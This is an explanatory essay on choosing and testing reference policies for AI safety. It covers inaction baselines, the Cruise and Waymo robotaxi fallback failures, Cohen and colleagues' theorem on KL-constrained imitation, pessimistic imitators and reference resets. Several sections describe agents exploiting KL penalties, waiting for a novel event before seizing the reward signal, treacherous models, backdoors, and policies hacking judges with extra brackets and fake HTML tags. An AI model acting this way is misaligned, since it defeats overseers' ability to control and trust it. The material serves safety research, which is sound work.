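Inaction is an unsafe baseline for a car on a motorway, and Lindner and colleagues argue that it can also be unsafe for other tasks that need continuous control. The problem is worst for the stepwise inaction baseline, because its reference at every step is a moving car that nobody is steering.

Suppose a car is on a long bend where one second without steering would put it into the barrier. The agent earns 0.1 for progress in each one-second step, and the penalty weight lambda is 0.2. The deviation from the no-steering baseline is 1 if the car is intact in one case and wrecked in the other. Steering then scores 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 at every step, while letting the car crash scores 0, so the agent does better by crashing.

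A deviation measure that counts only losses removes the penalty for steering, but it also doesn't penalize the agent for driving into the barrier, because that outcome is no worse than the baseline.

Running the inaction baseline from the start is safer if the car was parked when the agent took control, because the car would stay parked. But if a human driver hands over control at full speed, that baseline also ends in a crash.

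Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe and use it instead of inaction as the baseline. For a car, this might mean staying in lane, slowing down and stopping on the hard shoulder. They warn that this takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible, and they regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before impact penalties are usable there. If the penalty uses rollouts, it would also compare the agent's ordinary driving with a car parked on the hard shoulder, so a normal journey could count as a large impact.

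### Cruise: the wrong fallback after a collision

Pulling over may seem an obviously safe policy for a car, and the robotaxi company Cruise built it into its vehicles as one of several responses to a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software decided whether to pull over or stay put based on the other road users involved, the location of the impact and its apparent severity.

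Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as possible.

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. Ahead of them, a pedestrian crossing against the signal had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state regulator.

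| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet before the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
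| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The vehicle dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over, at speeds of up to 7.7 mph. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software selected the wrong response because its description of the collision was wrong.

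The software classified this collision as a side impact, whereas a frontal one would have triggered an emergency stop. It located the impact using tracking data from just before contact, when the pedestrian was mostly hidden from the relevant lidar sensors and they could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. Recognising her as a person wouldn't have changed the response, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a vehicle like a pedestrian.

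A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was meant to take it. But the map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position as a suitable place to stop.

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the first impact, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. Koopman instead stresses Exponent's own calculation that braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in the lane would have prevented contact. Both agree that, after the impact, an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

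Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already moving again. Koopman recommends that after any detected collision the car wait briefly for their help, and not move until the system knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone under the car. He suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the opposite design.

Dragging someone is far worse than blocking a lane unnecessarily for a minute. If it is 1,000 times as bad, pulling over is the better choice only when the probability that someone is under the car is below about 0.1%. A rule that acts on the most likely description of the collision ignores this difference in harm.

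Ordinary driving was unlikely to expose the fault beforehand. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If such collisions occur at random, the chance of at least one in that distance is between 5% and 39%.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that would have kept the car stationary. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation in an *ODI Resume* (2025), which records that Cruise had since ceased operations.

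### Waymo: a fallback that overloads when many cars need it

Staying put and asking a human for help would have been much safer for the Cruise car. But the same response can fail when hundreds of cars use it, as it did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and in some cases the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, when it had far less traffic to handle.

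Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve the car manually.

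These were stops, not separate cars, and some had causes other than dark signals. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably mistook stops for cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. It reports at least 63 manual retrievals.

Besides causing traffic jams, the stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stationary Waymo car blocked its way. Firefighters at the burning substation that had caused the power cut had to move another car, and a third blocked a fire crew on its way to a different fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, and spent most of that time on hold.

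The agency received reports of 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that its records are incomplete and that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so ending new trips didn't immediately clear the roads.

#### Why the number of cars matters

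Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. During a power cut, each car drives for an average of five minutes before it needs another answer. A fleet of 30 cars makes at most about six requests a minute, which the workers can handle easily.

With 300 cars, the workers still provide only 20 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 15 minutes on average. The car drives for five of those minutes and waits for ten, so about 200 cars are stationary at any time. The response is the same in both fleets, and a test with one car, or even 30, would not reveal the problem.

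Traffic makes the problem worse because a car with permission to move can still be stuck. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on technology and law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the road may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system and its remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as having a power cut so that its cars ask for help less often. This should help in another power cut, but an earthquake or communications failure could make many cars stop for a different reason. SFMTA therefore wants companies to prepare emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and test them with city agencies.

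The same calculation applies to software agents that pause for human approval. Pausing is safe for one agent if a delay does no harm, but thousands of agents may pause together when a shared service fails.

### A checklist before relying on a reference

The first five tests are mainly for KL penalties, the sixth is for impact penalties and the rest are for fallbacks.

1. List the outcomes that the reference must avoid, then run it without the learned policy and count them. If 30,000 independent samples contain no instance of a bad response, its true rate under those conditions is below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the reference imitates trusted people, test the imitation rather than relying on their record.

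2. Test with the prompts, tools and surrounding software that the system will use in practice. One backdoor in *Kerkoporta* worked when a particular scheduling tool was present and never worked without it. Passing this test doesn't rule out an unknown trigger.

3. Collect examples of the reference's bad behaviour and score them with the proxy reward. If they score as well as good behaviour, training has no reason to make them rarer. If they score higher, it will make them more common.

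4. Fine-tune several copies of the reference on harmless data, with light and heavy settings, and repeat the safety tests on each copy. A sharp decline means that a KL penalty needs to be tighter or that the reference needs more safety training.

5. Run a short pilot with two different references and otherwise identical settings. Harmful behaviour that appears with only one of them probably comes from that reference.

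6. Simulate an impact baseline from states in the middle of the task, including the moment when the agent takes over from a person. Reject the baseline if following it causes damage that the agent should avoid.

7. For each possible situation, force the system to use every available fallback, including the wrong ones, and record the harm. This would have included a pull-over with a person under the car. If one mistake is far worse than the others, require stronger evidence before the system can make it.

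8. Hide objects from the sensors, introduce map errors and delay the data. Run-time checks on an unverified fallback, like those of Mehmood and colleagues, also need this test, because a simulation that leaves out the pedestrian would approve the pull-over.

9. Change the situation after the fallback has started, and measure how long it takes to stop or choose another response. The Cruise car moved for about four seconds before the unusual wheel rotation triggered another stop.

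10. Trigger the fallback in the whole fleet at once, with the staff, communications and road space that would really be available. Include the emergency services, and measure how long they wait for an answer and for someone to move a vehicle. Repeat the test before the fleet grows substantially.

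## When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

Tests of a reference policy mostly show its usual behavior, so they can miss rare actions that reinforcement learning can find. This matters most when the reference is an imitation, because an imitator usually gives some small probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent can base its whole strategy on such actions, and that a KL constraint won't reliably prevent this.

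### Why closeness doesn't carry over

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that if two towns are each within 10 km of a third, they are within 20 km of each other. So in the earlier example, a policy could match a good imitator exactly and still be infinitely far from the demonstrators, because the imitator gave a probability of 1% to an action they never took. If that action is disabling a safety log, the policy could take it 10% of the time, ten times as often as the imitator, and be only 0.14 nats from the imitator.

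The imitator's 1% isn't necessarily a training error, because someone who has watched a person make 1,000 decisions shouldn't be certain about the next one.

### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues model the imitator as Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data. A program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. Programs that predict badly then lose weight. The imitator's prediction, ξ, is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. Nobody can compute ξ exactly, but it represents an extremely careful learner that rules out no program in advance.

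The theorem shows that when something happens for the first time, an agent can stop imitating people and start pursuing nearly the maximum reward. If the new event and the reward are simple to describe, the switch requires little KL divergence, however long the agent then keeps running.

In symbols, let E be the new event, U the reward function, h the history so far, and v any expected reward below the maximum that the agent could achieve. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Then there is a policy π with an expected reward above v and

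KL(π ‖ ξ) < K(E) + K(U) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d bits.

The constant d doesn't depend on E, U or v. K(U) is small if U just adds up the agent's rewards. The third term is harder to interpret, but it need not be large. A policy that only has to earn half the maximum can use a power of two as its target. Specifying the exponent takes roughly 20 to 30 bits, even if ξ gave the history a probability of 2^(−1,000,000).

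### How the proof works

The proof constructs programs that imitate people until E happens and then behave differently:

1. Take any program in the imitator's collection and call it s. Build a second program that runs s until E happens and then follows a nearly reward-maximising policy.
2. The second program is longer than s by at most the number of bits in the bound, which we can call D. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2⁻ᴰ times that of s.
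3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. The same construction works for every s, so the switching programs together hold at least 2⁻ᴰ of the total weight when E happens.
5. The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2⁻ᴰ times the probability that the reward-maximising policy gives it. The log-ratio of the two is at most D bits for the whole sequence, so the divergence is too.

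A smaller example shows why the penalty applies only once. Suppose an imitator gives a weight of 0.001 to the hypothesis that, after a power cut, the demonstrator presses a certain button at every step. Under all its other hypotheses, the demonstrator never presses it. A policy that starts pressing the button incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, for the first press. The imitator then becomes certain that the demonstrator presses the button at every step, so further presses add no penalty. If the imitator had treated each press as an independent one-in-a-thousand event, the penalty for 100 presses would have been 691 nats.

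Suppose D is 50 bits, or 34.7 nats. A limit of 0.3 nats per token would allow that much divergence after 116 tokens. Keeping the probability of the switch below 1% would require limiting total divergence to about 0.29 nats over the agent's lifetime. The 50 bits are only an illustration, because the theorem doesn't give a value for d, and the total might be much larger for a real system.

A high reward isn't always harmful. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with cases where the surest way to get nearly the maximum reward permanently is to take control of the reward signal and stop people from interfering. An agent that didn't need to act right away could imitate the reference without incurring a KL penalty, wait for a simple new event and then stop imitating it.

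### Why more training data hardly helps

More data makes the imitator a better approximation of people in familiar situations, but the bound doesn't directly depend on the amount of data. As data accumulates, simple events become less likely to be new, so K(E) rises. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in a person's second month of life with the simplest new event in their last month.

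K(E), the complexity of the simplest event still to come, provably grows more slowly, eventually, than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof relies on the fact that "step number T has arrived" is always a new event, and some future values of T are very easy to describe. For example, a typical 100-digit number takes about 330 bits to specify, but 10 to the power of 100 takes far fewer.

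This result covers events at any future time, whereas a real agent would need such an event to occur during its deployment. The next very simple step number might come long after the agent has been switched off. But step numbers are only one source of new events. Self-driving cars, for example, still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### Why total variation would be worse

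Total variation, which adds up how much probability has moved, is a poor alternative to KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy under a total-variation limit takes an action more often than the reference does only if that action maximises expected reward. This holds even if the reference is the trusted policy itself.

Suppose the reference gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a better answer 10% of the time, and never uses an exploit. The proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 10, respectively. Suppose also that a limit lets the policy move five percentage points of probability, whether to the better answer or to the exploit. The policy gets the highest proxy reward by moving all five points from the ordinary answer to the exploit, which it then uses 5% of the time. Any finite limit on KL divergence would rule the exploit out, but only because this reference, unlike most imitators, gives it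 a probability of exactly zero.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the Mixtral base model played the student. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more positive replies. The episode ended after 256 tokens. The teacher's reference policy was also the Mixtral base model.

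They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but couldn't find a coefficient that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They then designed a policy network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the episode and that chose, at each token, how much of the remainder to use. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

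The agents drifted towards empty messages instead of learning to encourage the student, which led the student to reply with nothing too. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and it takes up few tokens, so more replies fit into the episode. For example, if an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens, an episode would have room for six rewards, worth at most 6 in total. Exchanges of 8 tokens would allow 32 rewards of 0.5, worth 16 in total.

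As in the theorem, most of the KL divergence came early, much of it from the first few empty messages. After those, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing it added little divergence. The agents with a 20-nat KL budget also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more rewards. The 10-nat budget was too small for that switch, and those agents were only moderately successful at keeping the conversation empty.

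Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, though the lower average might have been expected to make the agents behave more normally.

They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts.

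| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points, so the ranking is clear. A larger budget made the teacher worse and simpler.

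### How much the experiment supports the theory

According to the theory, an imitator has to give some probability to things the demonstrator would never do, and an agent can exploit that probability. The theory's other two claims are that policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe, and that simple behaviour is especially hard for an imitator to rule out, particularly in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that these high-reward policies are simple untested, because silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward.

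The experiment also didn't test whether agents would wait for a new event, since they began moving towards silence in their first few messages. A more direct test would include an event that the base model had never seen and measure whether a trained agent saved its budget until that event.

It is also uncertain how far the agents moved from real teachers. Cohen and colleagues note that a policy which always does something can stay within 10 nats of the reference only if the reference does it at least once in about 22,000 conversations. They doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore a student even that often, and infer that the agents were more than 10 nats from human behaviour. But this calculation holds only if the agent goes silent in nearly every conversation. If it did so in half of them, it could stay within 10 nats even if teachers did so only once in two billion conversations. Nobody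 measured how often teachers go silent, so the inference is plausible but not established.

The theory is about an ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, and a real network may give far less probability to competent reward-seeking. The theorem also shows only that a low-divergence policy exists, not that training will find it. Cohen and colleagues accept that current base models and reinforcement learning are too weak to show the full failure, but argue that problems in an ideal learner should make people wary of models that come closer to it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites recent work suggesting that neural networks may succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction. If that is right, better base models might make the problem worse.

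The experiment is good evidence for a more modest conclusion, that a model can imitate people fluently and still let an agent adopt a simple pattern that people would avoid, with only a small KL penalty. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader compares this to adversarial images, in which small pixel changes fool a classifier. The reader suggests also checking whether a summary of the text looks normal. A summary of a silent lesson would look strange even if each token added little to the KL penalty, but this idea needs testing.

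### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL constraint but changing the imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its models of the demonstrator. They would replace it with the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

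It ranks the models by posterior weight to decide which are plausible. A model stays in the top set if its weight is at least alpha times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

| Model | Posterior weight | Answer | Refuse | Disable the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| C | 4.9% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| D | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
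| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | | 76% | 22% | 2.1% |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 50% | 10% | 0% |

Model D's weight is below 1% of the total, so the pessimistic imitator ignores it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the other three models assigns to it. These probabilities add up to 60%, so the imitator asks for help 40% of the time. If alpha were small enough to include D, every action would have a probability of zero and the imitator would always ask.

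The guarantee follows from taking the lowest value. If the true demonstrator is one of the models in the top set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Lowering the reference's probabilities can only increase the divergence from it, so

KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ demonstrator).

Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do something, no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator will do it either. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

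The true demonstrator stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if alpha is less than δ times the demonstrator's starting weight. If that weight is one in a million and designers accept a 1% chance of failure, alpha must be below 0.00000001. Designers have to guess the starting weight, though, and the guarantee fails if none of the models matches the demonstrator.

The learned policy has to be able to ask for help too. In the example, a policy that always acted would diverge from the pessimistic imitator by at least ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, on this one decision. Twenty similar decisions would use up a 10-nat budget before the policy had improved on anything.

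### How often it would ask for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubes of the help probabilities over all time is finite, so the imitator must ask for help less often as time goes on. They also tested the imitator in a simulation of a travel agency, where it learned to choose restaurant features for three fussy clients, each of whom would leave if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The simulation used 531,441 possible models of the human agent and covered 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which included a client request. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of client requests, and no client left.

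This is encouraging, but the theory doesn't explain why it went so well. If all the models start with equal weight, the proven bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the bound's dependence on the demonstrator's starting weight a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved.

A debate under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post about their paper, shows how the number of requests for help could become unmanageable. Suppose each wrong model differs from the true one on only a single decision, and that decision is different for every model. The imitator then has to ask for help almost once per model, which could be impossibly often for a realistic class of models.

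A co-author of the paper replied that early data would quickly eliminate most wrong models. The long-run number of requests would then depend on the weight of treacherous models relative to the correct one. A treacherous model predicts accurately until a wrong prediction would be especially harmful, like the switching programs in the theorem's proof. The co-author expected the correct model to be simpler, since a treacherous model has to compute the right answer and also determine when to depart from it.

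The critic disagreed, because a program can be shorter than another program it contains. If the shortest treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the correct model, out of a trillion, its starting weight is 2¹⁰⁰ times as large. Neither side could measure this for real networks, so it's unclear whether a faithful version of the method would ask for help occasionally or almost constantly.

### Why nobody can build it yet

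The pessimistic imitator needs every plausible model of the demonstrator and each one's posterior weight, but ordinary training produces only one network. Cohen and colleagues therefore have no experiments with their repair. Training several networks and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a first step, but five networks trained on similar data could all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

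*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a related method that engineers can run now. The method draws a response from one of several models at random and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average over all the models. If no response is accepted within R attempts, the system abstains.

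Suppose one of three models has a backdoor and gives a harmful response a probability of 30%, while the other two give it one in a million. With s set to 2, the method accepts that response about once in every 100,000 times it is drawn. The overall risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are. But even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, and the system would usually abstain when they do. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so risks can build up over a long task.

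*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a similar top set of theories to estimate danger rather than to choose actions. If the true theory of the world stays in the set, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability predicted by any theory in the set. A guard could use this limit to block actions, but the guard needs the same unavailable set of theories.

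### Handing control to a mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen drop the KL constraint but still have the agent ask for help. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying anything new. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

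Suppose L is 999 and the agent assigns probability p to receiving −999 at every step from now on. Its expected value is at most 1 − 1,000p, so the mentor takes over once p reaches 0.2%. A simple new event triggers the takeover because an open-minded predictor can't rule out that everything changes afterwards. The agent becomes cautious through the same reasoning that made ordinary imitation unsafe.

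Ebtekar and Cohen prove that for any simple event, a large enough L ensures that the agent never causes it before a mentor does. Each extra bit of complexity in the event requires L to double, which also roughly doubles the proven limit on how often the mentor has to step in for safety. Like the pessimistic imitator, this agent is an idealisation that nobody can compute, and they say that experiments are needed to find out whether the trade-off is acceptable. They also warn that the agent might create a successor without these restrictions, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

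Both designs limit the good an agent can do as well as the harm. A reader in the LessWrong discussion objects that staying close to human behaviour works only until people want something they couldn't do themselves. Curing malaria, for example, might involve steps that no demonstrator would think of. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this and aim for performance that is somewhat better than human without being catastrophic. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has a similar limit, because it is as cautious about beneficial new events as about harmful ones. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, but designers would first have to establish that those mentors are safe.

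## Keeping the reference up to date

Testing a reference shows only that it was acceptable for a particular system at a particular time. The learned policy may later become far more capable than the reference, the world may change, or engineers may alter the system. Engineers can then replace the reference, but they need separate evidence that the new one is safe.

### Why training runs replace their references

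On AIME, a US mathematics competition, the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero answered 15.6% of problems correctly before reinforcement learning and 77.9% afterwards. By the end, its starting model was a poor guide to how it should reason. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) to give the policy room to explore while keeping training stable.

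Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, had a related problem when training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA. Over time, the KL penalty could dominate the loss, which made the updates smaller. The team replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy when validation scores fell or stopped improving, or when the divergence suddenly rose. They also cleared the optimiser's record of earlier updates. When they extended the first stage of training without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. They didn't test the two changes separately, so clearing the optimiser may explain some of the recovery.

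He and colleagues automated the decision for image generators. Their method, GARDO, resets the reference when the divergence passes a threshold, or after a maximum number of steps if it doesn't. They trained one model to render text and another to follow instructions about the number and position of objects. The table also gives each model's score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that wasn't used in the training.

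| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text training | Object score | HPSv3 after object training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Fixed reference | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO matched the task scores of training without a penalty and avoided most of the loss in image quality, though the fixed reference preserved quality better. GARDO also penalises only suspicious images and rewards variety, so the table doesn't show what the resets contributed.

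Resetting the reference when the divergence rises makes sense if the policy is improving. But a sudden rise can also mean that the policy has found an exploit, and a reset would then remove the penalty for using it. It is safer to pause and read some of the policy's outputs first.

A reference can also follow the policy gradually, as a moving average. For example, engineers might set the reference's weights after each step to 99% of their old values plus 1% of the policy's. The original weights make up 37% of the mixture after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. Updating gradually avoids sudden jumps but provides no natural point to test the new reference.

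### How resets loosen the penalty

Suppose training reaches the optimum in each round between resets. The first round multiplies each response's probability under the original model, ρ(y), by exp(r(y)/beta) and rescales the results. These become the next reference, so the second round multiplies them by exp(r(y)/beta) again. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

ρ(y) × exp(k × r(y)/beta).

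This is also the optimum of a single run with a coefficient of beta/k, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues) points out. Four rounds at a beta of 2 therefore permit as much drift from the original reference as one round at a beta of 0.5.

In the earlier example, the original model gave a bad response a probability of 0.0001 and the proxy reward overrated it by 5 points. With a beta of 2, resets have the following effect.

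| Round | Probability of the bad response | Divergence from the current reference | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.002 nats | 0.002 nats |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.02 nats | 0.06 nats |
| 3 | 15% | 0.23 nats | 0.98 nats |
| 4 | 69% | 0.72 nats | 5.7 nats |

The training code penalises only the divergence in the third column, which never exceeds 0.72 nats. Those divergences total 0.98 nats over the four rounds, but the policy is 5.7 nats from the model that engineers approved. Engineers should therefore keep a copy of the original model and log the divergence from it throughout training.

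They could also add a second, permanent penalty towards the original model, with coefficient c. If L is the amount by which training has raised the bad response's log-odds, each round changes it to

(beta × L + 5) / (beta + c).

L never exceeds 5/c, the limit for a single run with coefficient c, regardless of the number of resets. With c at 1, the bad response would stay at or below 1.5%. These limits are guaranteed only at the optimum, so they need testing in real runs. The permanent penalty would also hold back some useful learning.

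The calculation assumes the reverse KL. DeepSeek-AI and Liu et al. put the K3 estimate in the loss, which gives the gradient of the forward KL, so the exact numbers don't apply to their runs. Their coefficients were also only 0.001 and 0.0001. Even without resets, a reverse KL penalty with a beta of 0.001 would let one extra point of reward multiply a response's odds by e^1000. A penalty this weak can slow the policy's movement, but it can't keep a rewarded response rare for long.

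DeepSeek-AI didn't rely on the penalty to prevent reward hacking. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. In a later stage of 1,700 steps, it used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 steps, because training with them for longer could lead to hacking.

### Why resets can still improve the result

The formula suggests that resets are just an indirect way of lowering beta. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts. Their method reset the reference every 200 steps. An 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled the training data and judged the finished summaries. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to a reference summary.

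| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | TR-DPO (DPO with resets) | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets considerably improved three of the four GRPO models. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. The runs with resets used a much larger beta in each round. For the smaller Pythia model, it was between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for the fixed reference.

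For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed beta that Ackermann and colleagues tried worked as well as resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering beta to beta/2, beta/3 and so on in successive rounds, which should have the same optimum as resetting. This improved on a fixed beta but did worse than resets. In one comparison, a run with resets and a run with a weaker fixed penalty reached roughly the same proxy reward, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward.

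Their explanation is that real training doesn't go straight to the optimum, and that resets lead it through regions where the reward model is more accurate. An exploit often depends on a narrow feature, such as a particular arrangement of brackets that confuses a judge, so the reward has a sharp peak and a small change to the response removes the advantage. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient became large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the peak became flatter and the reward model agreed better with the gold model. The next round therefore started where the reward model was more accurate. This suggests waiting a while after the reward levels off before resetting. Longer rounds did generally work better, although they took more computing.

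The benefit may depend on the task. In a test on general instructions, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, resets gave win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for three sizes of Qwen model, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for an ordinary KL penalty. The summarisation result is good evidence that resets can improve ordinary answers, but neither experiment measured whether rare harmful answers became more common.

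### Training without a reference

If flat regions are what matter, training can aim for them directly. Gradient regularisation does this without a reference policy, by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared size from the training objective. The code estimates the effect of this term by calculating the gradient, shifting the weights slightly along it, and calculating the gradient again.

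Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a KL penalty on school maths problems. In one version, a rule checked the answers. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with access to the correct solution scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the trained models' true accuracy.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
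| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a judge scored the answers and there was no KL penalty, the larger model almost stopped solving problems. Policies in these runs learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, and gradient regularisation worked even better. But when a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty didn't help and made the smaller model less accurate.

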